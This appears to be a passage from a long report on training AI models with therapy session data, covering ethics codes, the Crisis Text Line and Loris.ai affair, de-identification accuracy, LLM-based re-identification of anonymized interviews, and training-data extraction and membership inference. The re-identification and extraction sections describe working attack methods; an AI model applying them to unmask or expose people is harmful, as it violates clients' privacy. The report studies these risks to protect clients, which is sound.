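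Counselors have a firmer rule, which requires a client's written permission to transfer records to a third party unless an exception to confidentiality applies, according to Elite Learning's *National Social Work Ebook Continuing Education*, which reprints parts of the ACA's code. The 2026 draft of the code keeps that rule and adds several on AI. Counselors would have to get consent before using AI at any point in counseling and switch it off if the client asks. They could not end treatment because a client refused AI documentation. That protection would have strengthened Quinn's position, since a client who fears losing her therapist can't freely refuse.

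The sections on confidentiality and technology in the draft ACA Code of Ethics do not mention model training. They would require permission before "any person" reviews a session transcript, which would cover an engineer reading it but perhaps not a program processing it. The ACA later took the draft down to revise it and planned to publish a final code in fall 2026. NBCC's *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* reports that details on AI will go into separate guidelines, which the ACA can change more quickly.

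The code of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW) requires informed consent before audio or video recording. NASW's *AI and Social Work* warns that AI tools expose client data to outside vendors, and tells social workers to vet those vendors and minimize identifiers. A workgroup revising the code has recommended supplemental guidance on AI. NASW surveyed 1,179 social workers between October 2025 and February 2026 and found that they used AI cautiously and that many wanted clearer guidance.

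These codes bind professionals, not software companies. A therapist can follow every rule on recording and still use a vendor whose contract lets it de-identify transcripts and train models on them. The codes could close much of this gap by requiring therapists to refuse such contracts unless the client has separately opted in to the training.

Surveys of the public suggest that many clients would be wary, though they do not measure willingness to donate sessions. NPR cites a national YouGov survey in which about 11 percent of Americans were open to using AI for mental health care and 8 percent trusted it. In a survey by the health research organization KFF, about 77 percent worried about how AI systems would store and use their health information. NPR gives no sample size for either survey. A person could dislike the idea of an AI therapist and still donate a transcript to help train human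 therapists, so a separate survey should ask whether willingness to donate depends on who would benefit. Eysenbach cites research finding that people generally distrust commercial uses of their data more than pure research.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

Crisis Text Line had a good purpose and an ethics committee but still lost track of what people had agreed to. It is a US nonprofit whose trained volunteers answer text messages from people in crisis, free and at any hour. By early 2022 it had held more than 6.7 million conversations.

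Everyone who texted Crisis Text Line received an automatic reply linking to its terms of service and privacy policy. The terms allowed the organization to use conversations for purposes beyond helping the texter. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, EPIC (2022), quotes a 2016 page, from the organization's early years, that called commercial use of the data "gross" and explicitly ruled it out with the words "Never ever ever."

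The organization first used the conversations to support its own counseling service. Nancy Lublin, its cofounder and chief executive at the time, said in a 2015 talk that the words "numbs" and "sleeve" together were a 99 percent match for self-harm. When they appeared, the software suggested questions for the counselor to ask. The organization also analyzed incoming messages so that the people in most danger could reach a counselor first.

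Loris.ai began as a way to earn money from what the helpline had learned. Volunteers had told the board that their crisis training was useful at work, and Lublin proposed selling similar training to companies. The board set up Loris as a separate for-profit business, and Crisis Text Line kept a significant share and the right to a board seat. It gave Loris controlled access to conversations with identifying details removed, to build models for training people.

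Loris went on to sell customer service software. It claimed the software could detect a customer's mood and help an employee write a suitable reply. Its marketing presented the analysis of "nearly 200 million messages" from the helpline as the core of its AI. The company later said the AI had evolved to include data from e-commerce and other businesses.

Politico reported the arrangement on January 28, 2022. Crisis Text Line defended it by saying that the data was anonymized and that all texters consented to the terms. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, accepted that this might be legal consent but doubted that it was "actual meaningful, emotional, fully understood consent". EPIC had praised the organization's handling of data in 2018 without knowing about Loris. It now argued that no data-scrubbing technique or statement in the terms could make the commercial use ethical.

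Three days after the report, Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. Crisis Text Line's vice president, Shawn Rodriguez, said that Loris had not accessed any of the data since the beginning of 2020, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. By his account, the request came at least two years after Loris last accessed the data, so Loris could already have used it for training. Shout, a British helpline that uses Crisis Text Line's software, said that none of its data had gone to Loris.

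### The board member's account

The technology scholar danah boyd was a founding member of the Crisis Text Line board and voted to create Loris. Days after the Politico report, boyd (2022) published *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, a long post explaining how each use of the data had led to the next. She no longer believed in the decision by then, but her post was the fullest defense of it.

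She never thought the terms of service amounted to consent. "A ToS is not consent", she wrote, and she had advised her colleagues to assume nobody would read them. She still supported using conversations to train the helpline's own counselors, because she thought it would be unethical not to learn from past conversations when that could help the next person in crisis. For similar reasons, she supported their use by outside researchers who worked under contract, used scrubbed data, and studied questions that served the organization's mission.

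Loris was harder to justify. Some directors saw it as a way to make the helpline more financially secure. The board had rejected offers to buy the data outright. It had also considered billing insurers, but many texters had no insurance, and boyd believed insurers really wanted the data. She was drawn to Loris because teaching more people to handle a crisis might reduce the need for a helpline. She wrote that she would have voted against it had she known what she knew by 2022.

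Her argument is strongest for counselor training. Texters get help from counselors who learned from earlier texters, so it seems fair for their own conversations to help the next person in crisis, and their words stay within the service they contacted. With customer service software, the conversations leave that service and help unhappy shoppers instead of people in crisis. The texters get nothing back, except perhaps a better-funded helpline.

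To show that consent sometimes has to give way, boyd gave the example of sending emergency services to a texter whose life is in immediate danger, even if the texter has not agreed. Most people would accept overriding a person's wishes to save her life or someone else's when there is no time to persuade her. But Crisis Text Line had years to ask former texters whether a company could learn from their conversations, although contacting them would have carried its own risks.

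Texters could have their data deleted by sending a codeword, a right that boyd had argued for. The codeword appeared in the terms, and the organization trained counselors to explain it to texters who asked. But a person in crisis who had not read the terms would have had no reason to ask unless they suspected that their messages might be reused.

### The exchange in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*

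In 2019, Anthony Pisani and colleagues, several of whom sat on Crisis Text Line's data ethics committee, published a paper in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* on how the organization shared data with academic researchers. Tim Reierson, a former volunteer, objected to the paper in a 13-page open letter in November 2021, two months before the Politico story. He argued that the paper treated a link to the terms of service as a standard of consent, and that Crisis Text Line had a financial interest, through Loris, in the conclusion that its data was ethically sourced.

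The journal invited Reierson to write a shorter commentary and Pisani and colleagues to reply. It also published a correction that described the authors' ties to both organizations in more detail. Eysenbach, the journal's editor, then agreed in an editorial that a link to terms of service is not necessarily informed consent. But he denied that the paper had made such a link the standard, because the paper also required researchers to get approval from a review board. He found no evidence of wrongdoing that would justify a retraction, and noted that the academic members of the committee were unpaid and had apparently not been consulted about Loris.

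Eysenbach is right that the academic program had a safeguard that the Loris arrangement lacked. His view that Loris is a separate debate is less convincing, because the same people sent the same messages under the same terms, and the committee's work helped give the organization its reputation for handling data well. A research ethics committee cannot protect anyone from a business deal it never reviews. Eysenbach himself suggests that the "cardinal mistake" was to promise that no commercial entity would get the data and then change course.

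That promise would have been a problem even if every texter had read the terms. Someone who texted in 2016 and looked up the organization's policy would have read a plain statement that it would never allow commercial use. To use her conversation commercially later, the organization needed new consent from her, and in most cases it had no safe way to ask. It could have limited Loris to conversations from people who had separately opted in, but Loris would then have had much less data.

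### Fifty dollars for a recording

Asking clients directly and paying them might avoid the weaknesses of terms of service. WHYY's *The future of AI-powered therapy is here and mostly unregulated* describes an anonymous company that tried a version of this. Its website offered people in therapy $50, through Venmo or PayPal, for 45 minutes of clear audio from a session. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist who chairs the APA's Mental Health Technology Committee, said that she and her colleagues assumed the company was training a language model.

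A client who accepts payment for a recording of her therapy session makes a more deliberate choice than a Crisis Text Line user did, because she has to record the session, upload it and collect the money. The duty of confidentiality binds only her therapist, so she is free to tell her own story to anyone. If she may publish a memoir about her therapy, it is hard to see why she may not sell a recording of it.

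She is free to sell the recording, but her consent is not informed, because she doesn't know who is buying it, what the buyer will build, or whether it will go to someone else. If she changes her mind, she has no one to contact. A payment of $50 is too small to pressure most people, though it could matter to someone who is struggling to pay for therapy. She may also not realize that giving the recording to a stranger could waive her privilege over the session. In a divorce, her husband's lawyer might then obtain the recording.

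People other than the client have a stake in the recording. It contains her therapist's voice and professional work, and according to Jackson, clients were taping sessions without telling their therapists. That could be a crime in California, which generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. The recording also contains whatever the client said about her husband and her coworker. A memoir can expose them too, but its author can decide what to leave out and has to answer for what she publishes.

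Jackson did not object to recording itself. In graduate school, she recorded sessions so that a supervisor could give her feedback. Those clients had agreed to conditions, including anonymized personal information and an audience limited to therapists in training. A company could offer similar terms for AI training. It would have to identify itself, describe the model, get the therapist's agreement, remove details about other people, and hold the recording for a few weeks before training so that the client could reconsider. If the client still wanted to sell the recording, refusing her would require a strong reason.

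Secret recording also affects clients who would never sell their sessions, because a therapist who suspects that any session might end up in a stranger's dataset may speak more cautiously to every client. Jackson advises clients to ask their therapist's permission before recording, and to be wary of selling a session when they do not know how the buyer will use or store it.

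## Removing identities from transcripts, and recovering them

Under HIPAA, a vendor whose contract allows it can de-identify a client's transcript and use it without her permission. Her privacy then depends on how many identifying details the vendor removes and what someone could work out from the remaining words.

### Finding the identifiers

The software first has to find the names, places, dates and other identifiers. The oldest tools use patterns and lists. *Development and evaluation of a de-identification procedure for a case register* (Fernandes, Cloete and colleagues, 2013) describes one built for CRIS, a research database of psychiatric records from a large mental health provider in South London. For each patient, the software takes the name, address, date of birth and contacts from the forms in her file and masks them wherever they appear in her notes. It cannot recognize a misspelled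 surname or a nickname that nobody entered on a form. If a patient is called Mark, it also masks the word "mark" in a note about a test score.

Other tools learn from examples that people have labeled, so they can recognize an unfamiliar name from the words around it, but they can fail badly on text unlike those examples. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39 percent of the names in nursing notes from another source, while dictionary tools found 97 percent.

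General-purpose language models can remove identifying details when given written instructions. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, tested eight models on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston, in which human annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the best balance between removing too little and too much, caught 96 percent. TiDE, an older tool built for this task, caught 76 percent, but it was tested without the list of each patient's known identifiers that it normally receives.

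Many of the identifiers Sonnet missed were local shorthand, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital. When the researchers described this kind of identifier in the instructions, such misses fell from 61 to 13. Therapy clients also use local shorthand, and a developer that collects sessions from thousands of towns can't list in advance what residents call each factory or bar.

### Replacing them

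Suppose the married woman tells her therapist that her husband was away on the weekend she spent with her coworker. The software can treat the names in three ways:

| Replacement | The sentence in the transcript |
|---|---|
| None | Daniel was in Tucson the weekend I stayed with Marcus. |
| Blanks | XXXX was in XXXX the weekend I stayed with XXXX. |
| Labels | [HUSBAND] was in [CITY] the weekend I stayed with [COWORKER]. |
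| Stand-ins | Peter was in Fresno the weekend I stayed with Luis. |

Replacing names with labels such as "[HUSBAND]" keeps relationships clear, whereas blanks make it hard to follow who did what. Ong, Arnaout and colleagues (2025) used labels in transcripts of 77 therapy sessions for *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks*. But a counseling model trained on such transcripts might write the labels in its own replies.

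Stand-ins read naturally and hide some of the software's mistakes. If the software misses "Marcus", the transcript has Peter in Fresno the weekend she stayed with Marcus, and a reader can't tell which of the names is real. Specialists call this approach "hidden in plain sight", and *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)* (2026), a public collection of tutoring transcripts, uses it.

Stand-ins have to be consistent. If a client's husband Daniel becomes Peter in one session and Omar in the next, the training data will seem to describe two different men. According to *TIDE 2.0* (2026), few open tools produce stand-ins that are both realistic and consistent across one patient's notes. Invented details could also match a real person by chance. *Use of “Hidden in Plain Sight” de-identification methodology in electronic healthcare data* tested this on the records of 169,964 Scottish patients and found 94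 potential matches, most of them on gender, date of birth and postcode. The risk is small, and a developer can reduce it further by leaving out birth dates and postcodes, which a counseling model doesn't need.

### Human review

A person can then read the transcript and remove what the software missed. In Ong and colleagues' study, researchers checked all 77 transcripts. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* reports that its pattern-based software missed misspelled names and addresses, and recommends manual checking wherever AI models do the first pass.

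Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008) described de-identifying large databases by hand as prohibitively expensive, slow and prone to error in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*. Manual review also means another stranger reads the session. Running the de-identification software a second time is cheaper and can help. In *NLP-based removal of personally identifiable information from Hungarian electronic health records*, 147 of 12,472 identifiers remained after one pass and 41 after two.

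### Measuring what was missed

Researchers usually report recall, the share of real identifiers that the software removed, and precision, the share of its removals that were real identifiers. Raising one often lowers the other. In the Houston test, DeepSeek V3.2 had higher recall than Sonnet (98.3 percent) but made 2,264 unnecessary removals, compared with Sonnet's 679. *TIDE 2.0* cites a review in which physicians found that most unnecessary removals changed the clinical meaning of a note.

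Software with 99 percent recall can still leave identifiers in a large share of transcripts, because one transcript can contain many identifiers. Suppose each transcript has 30 and the software catches each one independently with probability *r*. It then catches all 30 with probability *r*³⁰. At 99 percent recall, that is 0.74, so about 26 percent of such transcripts still contain at least one identifier.

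| Recall | Identifiers left per transcript, on average | Transcripts with at least one left |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 1.2 | 71% |
| 97.7% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 3% |

The first row uses Sonnet's recall in Houston. The second uses the recall that *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)* reports on 100 transcripts its software had not seen. The second figure is probably the better guide to therapy because those transcripts are also of conversations.

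The risk that software will miss at least one of a client's identifiers grows with the number of sessions. The collection that Chen and colleagues studied has 1,610 sessions from 37 clients, an average of about 44 each. If each session had 30 identifiers and the software caught 99 percent of them, the chance that it would catch every identifier in one client's 44 sessions would be less than one in 500,000.

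Real errors are not independent. A therapist who misspells a client's surname once may do so throughout the file, and software that relies on spelling will miss it every time. Because errors cluster, fewer transcripts contain a leftover identifier than the table suggests, but those that do contain more of them. Many leftover identifiers, such as the date of a dental appointment, are harmless by themselves. In 500 CRIS notes, Fernandes and colleagues found that the software had masked 97.6 percent of identifiers and missed 89, of which 63 were misspellings. They counted a potential breach only when three or more missed identifiers appeared for the same patient, and found one such case. That threshold seems too high for therapy, where a rare surname could be enough to identify a client.

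The published rates are less exact than they look, partly because they are measured against human annotations, which can miss identifiers. The models in the Houston test removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 instances, and all were real identifiers. Nearly three-quarters of the marked identifiers were dates, so a good overall score could hide poor results on rarer kinds. Researchers also disagree about whether removing part of a name counts as a success. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) counted any change to an identifier as a success in its main results.

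### Identifying someone from ordinary details

Even perfect recall would not make a transcript anonymous. Suppose the woman lives in a city of 500,000. One resident in 500 has her job, which leaves 1,000 people. One in 10 of those is in her age group, which leaves 100. One in 50 of those lost a parent in the past year, which leaves about two.

This calculation assumes that the traits are independent, but they often are not. For example, people in their fifties are more likely to have just lost a parent than people in their twenties, so the real number could be higher or lower than two. But a transcript usually contains more than three facts, and a fourth could distinguish the two remaining people.

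None of the three facts is on HIPAA's Safe Harbor list. The city's name is on the list, but someone might still know the city because the transcripts came from a local clinic or because they still include the therapist's name. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* notes that the law often doesn't require removing the provider's name, and CRIS leaves clinicians' names in.

A longer list of identifiers to remove would not prevent re-identification, because almost any fact can identify someone to a reader who already knows enough about them. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no set of rules could specify what software should redact from free text, because whether a passage is private depends on its context. Removing identifiers does reduce the risk, according to the paper, but by an unknown amount.

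### Inferring traits from text

A reader can also infer facts the client never stated. For example, a client who mentions her senior prom in 2004 is about 40. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites 2024 work by Robin Staab and colleagues showing that language models can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from clues scattered through a text.

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* applied Staab's approach to counseling. A model searched real counseling transcripts for evidence of 21 traits and, on average, found evidence of about nine. It made a guess about age in 88 percent of the transcripts, sex in 86 percent, occupation in 26 percent and region of the country in 12 percent.

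The real clients' details were not available to check those guesses against, so the researchers measured accuracy on 240 synthetic chats. They gave one model a profile from a national health survey, told it to play that person and to treat personal information as private, and had a second model guess that person's traits from the chat. Its first guess was right 76.5 percent of the time overall, 93.5 percent for marital status and 64.8 percent for occupation.

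Age, sex and marital status describe too many people to identify anyone. In the example of the city, the job narrowed the search more than the other details did. Most single sessions in the real transcripts contained no evidence of the client's job, but a client who comes every week for a year will probably mention her work at some point. A developer that keeps her sessions linked therefore makes her easier to find than one that separates them.

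### Matching anonymous writing to a name

To identify a client, a stranger has to connect these traits to a named person, which used to take a skilled investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) showed that a language model with web search can do it in minutes for $1 to $4 a person. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, and asked the model to identify the user. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly.

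In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. They tuned the method so that 99 percent of the matches it reported were correct, and it found the right account for 45 percent of the profiles. A method adapted from earlier research on Netflix ratings found 0.1 percent.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were probably easier to identify than most, since someone who links to her LinkedIn profile is not trying to hide. Hacker News users also write a lot about their careers, which LinkedIn records. A therapy client who talks mainly about her marriage gives a stranger less to search for. Still, people become much easier to identify as the overlap between two sets of their writing grows. When Lermen and colleagues matched two sets of posts about films by the same Reddit users, they identified 3 percent of users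 whose posts had one film in common and 48 percent of those with ten or more, with 90 percent of the reported matches correct.

### Published interview transcripts

The closest public counterpart to a set of therapy transcripts is the 1,250 interviews Anthropic published in December 2025, in which its AI asked people about their use of AI at work. Some details were redacted, but within a day a computer scientist had identified some of the participants. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, reports that 24 of the 125 scientists interviewed had mentioned a publication, and that a model with web search linked six of the 24 to specific works. In some cases the work was a thesis with a single author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents. Lermen and colleagues later examined 33 of the scientists and judged that they had identified nine.

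Li asked Anthropic to take the interviews down, at least temporarily, and to ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of raw transcripts and had been told to leave out identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li thought participants could reasonably have expected anonymity, because the interviewer told some of them that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. A therapist could not tell clients to leave out all identifying information, because they could hardly explain their problems without it.

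Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish their work. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 interviews, they found 43 likely matches, or 3.4 percent. They could not confirm the matches because Anthropic had not released the participants' names.

Wen and Li had a model write 822 interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work, so the correct identities were known. The best models identified 47 to 48 percent of these people. On average, all the models tested identified 51 percent of professors with high confidence but only 6 percent of actors, who share their film credits with many other people.

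Removing names from these interviews did little to stop models from identifying the interviewees. Wen and Li took 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the interviewee and ran them through Presidio, a widely used masking tool from Microsoft. At least one model still identified the person in 85 percent of them. Presidio had changed less than half a percent of the characters, because the clues were in ordinary phrases about a role, a project or a number of years. The 85 percent figure does not apply to therapy clients in general, since everyone in the set had a public profile and had already been identified by a model. It does suggest that Presidio would add little protection for a client who was already identifiable from her story.

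Changing the details worked better. When Wen and Li replaced some of the true details in the 143 interviews with plausible false ones, the models' average success rate fell from 75 to 34 percent. Some models' outputs described the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. In most counseling sessions, a developer could safely change a veterinary nurse to a dental hygienist, but if a parent's death were changed to a divorce, the therapist's replies would no longer make sense.

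A wrong match can also hurt someone. When a model's search had found the right person but the model settled on another answer, it usually named a specific stranger. If the transcript was about an affair, that stranger could be accused of having the affair even if she had never been to therapy.

### A husband or an employer

The woman's husband could identify her without a web search, because he knows where she works, when she started therapy and which weekend he was in Tucson. If he could search the transcripts, he might recognize an argument over a canceled holiday and read about the affair a page later. Her employer might recognize a disciplinary meeting and learn that she is depressed. Both would find the record through details they already knew, and the harm would come from what they learned in the rest of it.

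Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring this risk in *A False Sense of Privacy*. They removed identifiers from real ChatGPT conversations with a commercial Microsoft tool, then gave a search program three reworded facts chosen at random from one conversation. The program picked out the right conversation 82 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when the identifiers were left in.

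Xin and colleagues also tried an anonymizer that Staab and colleagues designed, in which a language model guesses the writer's traits and then rewrites the text to prevent those guesses. The search still succeeded 65 percent of the time. The anonymizer targets traits such as age, income and occupation, so it can leave in other details, such as a canceled holiday.

These figures could be too high for a husband searching for his wife's therapy sessions. Every fact in the test came from the conversation, whereas he might remember things she never mentioned to her therapist. Chatbot users also ask about many different subjects, so their conversations are easier to tell apart than sessions that are all about unhappy marriages. On the other hand, he knows far more than three facts about her, which could make her sessions easier to find.

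De-identification can't easily protect a client from someone who knows her without ruining the transcript. Xin and colleagues tested Microsoft's tool on medical exam questions that describe patients and found that it left 74 percent of the information in place. Anyone training a medical model would want to keep much of that information, such as symptoms and history. In a therapy session, the details that someone who knows the client would recognize are often the ones she and her therapist are discussing.

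### Controlling who can read the transcripts

All of these attacks need a copy of the text and outside information to compare it with. Palacios and colleagues describe a real case in which researchers used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to Washington State hospital records that contained no names or addresses. Most therapy clients are never in the news, and many have no public page that describes their work. A stranger's chance of identifying them is probably well below the rates in these studies, though nobody has measured it on therapy transcripts.

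A developer can control who has the text, even though it can't control what a client's husband knows or what is on the web. To use CRIS, for example, a researcher applies to a committee chaired by someone who has used mental health services, and needs a contract that imposes the health service's duty of confidentiality. The records stay inside the hospital's network, and staff audit searches every week. The committee can withdraw access from anyone who searches for something outside the approved project. Fernandes and colleagues adopted these rules because they accepted that context could identify a patient even after perfect masking, for instance if the press had covered her case.

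Rules like these protect the woman very well from her husband, who could get access only by working on a project that used the records. They also protect her against better software in the future. On the 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, named 42 percent of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named up to 95 percent. An institution can tighten its rules as software improves, but it can't recall a dataset that people have already downloaded.

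An AI developer could adopt the same system for its engineers, with no web search on the machines that hold the transcripts. The remaining risks would be a break-in, a dishonest employee, or an employee who happens to recognize a client. But these controls would not cover the users of a model trained on the transcripts. A client's protection from those users would depend on how much of her text they could get the model to reproduce.

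## What models memorize from their training data

People who use a model trained on the married woman's sessions may be able to extract some of her words or find out that her sessions were in its training data. Researchers have studied both risks mainly with books, web pages and medical notes, and hardly at all with therapy sessions.

### What someone could learn from a model

A model has memorized a passage if its weights retain the passage in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. A model can memorize text that nobody manages to extract, as *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* points out, so a failed extraction does not prove that the text is absent from the weights.

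The usual test for word-for-word memorization takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Fifty tokens are about 37 words, so a chance match is very unlikely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used a more sensitive version. They multiplied the probabilities the model gave each of the 50 tokens to get its chance of producing the whole passage. Even at 90 percent per token, that chance is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. They counted a passage as extractable if the chance was at least 0.1 percent.

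A 37-word minimum works well for proving memorization, but it is a poor guide to harm in therapy. A client might disclose an affair in seven words, "I have been seeing someone from work," and the standard test would not count that sentence even if a model attached it to her name. A much shorter minimum would count stock phrases such as "How did that make you feel?", which any counseling model should produce. Neither minimum would detect a model that revealed the affair in words she never used.

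Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The tester already has the record and checks whether the model predicts it unusually well, since training lowers a model's error on the text it trains on. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) describes variants that reword the record or look only at its least predictable tokens, such as rare names and dates. Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the chance that the test scores a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

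Extraction could reveal what the woman said, whereas membership inference could reveal only that she had been in treatment. Even that can be sensitive, for instance if a developer trained the model only on records from an addiction clinic. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) notes that membership can also show where a patient received care. But a husband who has his wife's transcript to test already knows that she sees a therapist. The danger would be much greater if the test worked with only a few facts about her.

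Membership inference could also help a client check whether a text-therapy platform kept its promise not to train on her messages. If she has saved them, an expert could test the company's model for signs that it was trained on them.

### The exposure measure

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced a finer measure, called exposure, in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). Researchers plant a made-up secret, known as a canary, in the training data. It might be the sentence "My locker code is 482913." After training, they rank all one million six-digit codes by how likely the model considers each one in that sentence. Then they calculate:

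exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

If the true code ranks first among a million candidates, its exposure is about 19.9 bits. At rank 1,000 it is about 10 bits, and at rank 500,000 it is 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of codes someone working down the list would have to try.

A model that retained nothing about the canary would, on average, rank it near the middle of the list of candidates. An exposure of about 1 therefore indicates no memorization, as Jagielski (2023) explains in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*. Exposure can detect traces too faint to show up in the text a model writes. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that even a secret that ranks first among the candidates can fail to appear when the model answers.

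Exposure is less useful for measuring memorization of the secrets people tell therapists, because many of them have few possible values. The question of whether a client is having an affair has two possible answers, so the exposure of the right answer cannot exceed 1 bit, and a model with no information about the client would rank it first half the time. To find out whether a model reveals such facts, researchers have to ask it about many clients and compare the answers with those for similar people whose records were not in the training data.

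### From GPT-2 to whole books

*Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) recounts that Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in 2021. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, which showed that training a model to behave as a chatbot did not remove what it had memorized.

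Cooper, Lemley and colleagues later tested 14 models with publicly available weights to measure how much they had memorized of 200 books. Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. The researchers could generate an almost perfect copy of the Harry Potter book from its first few words. When they ran the same test on books published after the model's training, they found no memorized text except widely copied passages such as copyright notices and popular quotations.

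Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of random passages from the book collection, yet it had memorized some whole books. A counseling model could likewise have a low average and still have memorized almost all of one client's sessions. A developer would need to report results for the most exposed clients as well as for the typical one.

A single therapy transcript is probably more like an obscure book than like Harry Potter, which people have copied and quoted all over the internet. Less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel in the same study, could be extracted from any of the models. A model would probably not memorize a session that appeared once in a huge pretraining dataset.

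Models can also memorize only a limited amount of text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random data, which a model can predict only by storing it. The models stored about 3.6 bits for each of their parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes, while developers have trained a model of that size on roughly 7 terabytes of text. Morris and colleagues also found that membership inference gets harder as the dataset grows, and they predict that it will not work reliably on the average passage in most modern models. But 3.6 gigabytes is far more than one client's transcripts, and the limit does not determine which text a model memorizes.

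Exact matching also misses some of what models retain. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.42 percent of the Wikipedia passages tested could be extracted word for word from OLMo 2 32B, and 2.57 percent could be extracted when small differences were allowed. A slightly altered sentence about a client's affair would harm the client about as much as an exact copy.

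Safeguards on commercial models reduce extraction but don't prevent it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered book text from four such models available in 2025. They usually recovered a tenth of a book or less, but in a few cases nearly the whole book.

### What makes memorization more likely

Studies consistently link memorization to repetition. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) treats a passage as a candidate for "recitation" if it appears at least six times in the training data, because beyond that point the passage's predictability no longer indicates whether the model will memorize it.

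Larger models also tend to memorize more. Llama 3.1 8B memorized much less of one book than the 70B version did, although both had trained on it. This pattern does not hold for every text. By a strict measure, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model memorized slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B did.

Models reproduce more memorized text when the prompt quotes a longer stretch of the original. Cooper and colleagues gave models between 25 and 800 tokens of a book before asking for the next 50. More passages became extractable as the prompt grew, but the gains leveled off and many passages were never extracted. Few people could quote enough of a therapy session to write a long matching prompt. The woman's husband, for example, knows a great deal about her life but not the words she used to describe it.

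Fine-tuning adds repetition because developers often train a model on the same small dataset several times. With each pass, the model can learn more of the particular wording as well as the general pattern. A model might train on a session three times when fine-tuned on a few thousand sessions, but only once, among trillions of tokens, in pretraining.

### One story told in 40 sessions

Suppose the woman talks about the affair in 40 sessions and a developer makes three passes over them. The model then trains on 120 tellings of the story. She words it differently each week, so the risk that the model memorizes it depends partly on whether different versions reinforce one another.

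In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted 100-token passages in the fine-tuning data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model and used membership inference to measure how well the model had memorized each one.

| Versions of the passage in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten versions, with 32 tokens replaced in each variant | 0.68 |
| Ten versions, with 4 tokens replaced in each variant | 0.87 |
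| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |

Near-copies caused almost as much memorization as exact copies, and versions with about a third of their tokens replaced still caused some. Developers often delete repeated text before training, but a common method removes only exact repeats of at least 50 tokens, so it would miss nearly everything in the woman's 40 tellings.

A client who retells a story from memory probably changes the order and much more than a third of the words, so the experiment does not show that a model would memorize any one telling. The details most at risk of being memorized are probably those she repeats exactly, such as her coworker's name or a remark of her husband's that she keeps quoting. A developer could reduce this risk by using only a few sessions from each client, but the model would then learn less about how therapy develops over a year.

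### Memorization in fine-tuning

Estimates of how much models memorize during fine-tuning vary widely with the data. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports rates from 0.015 percent of sequences for general web text to 4.6 percent for emails from the energy company Enron. Chen and colleagues' therapy sessions could supply roughly 120,000 training examples. If each example counted as one sequence, models would memorize between 18 and about 5,500 of them at those rates.

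Therapy transcripts probably fall between the two extremes. The high rates for emails and conversations came largely from duplicated and templated text, which is rare in spoken sessions. But *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, which compared several tasks, found high memorization for dialogue. The 2026 study also found that researchers can predict fairly well, before fine-tuning a model, which sequences it will memorize. A developer could use these predictions to remove the riskiest passages from the transcripts.

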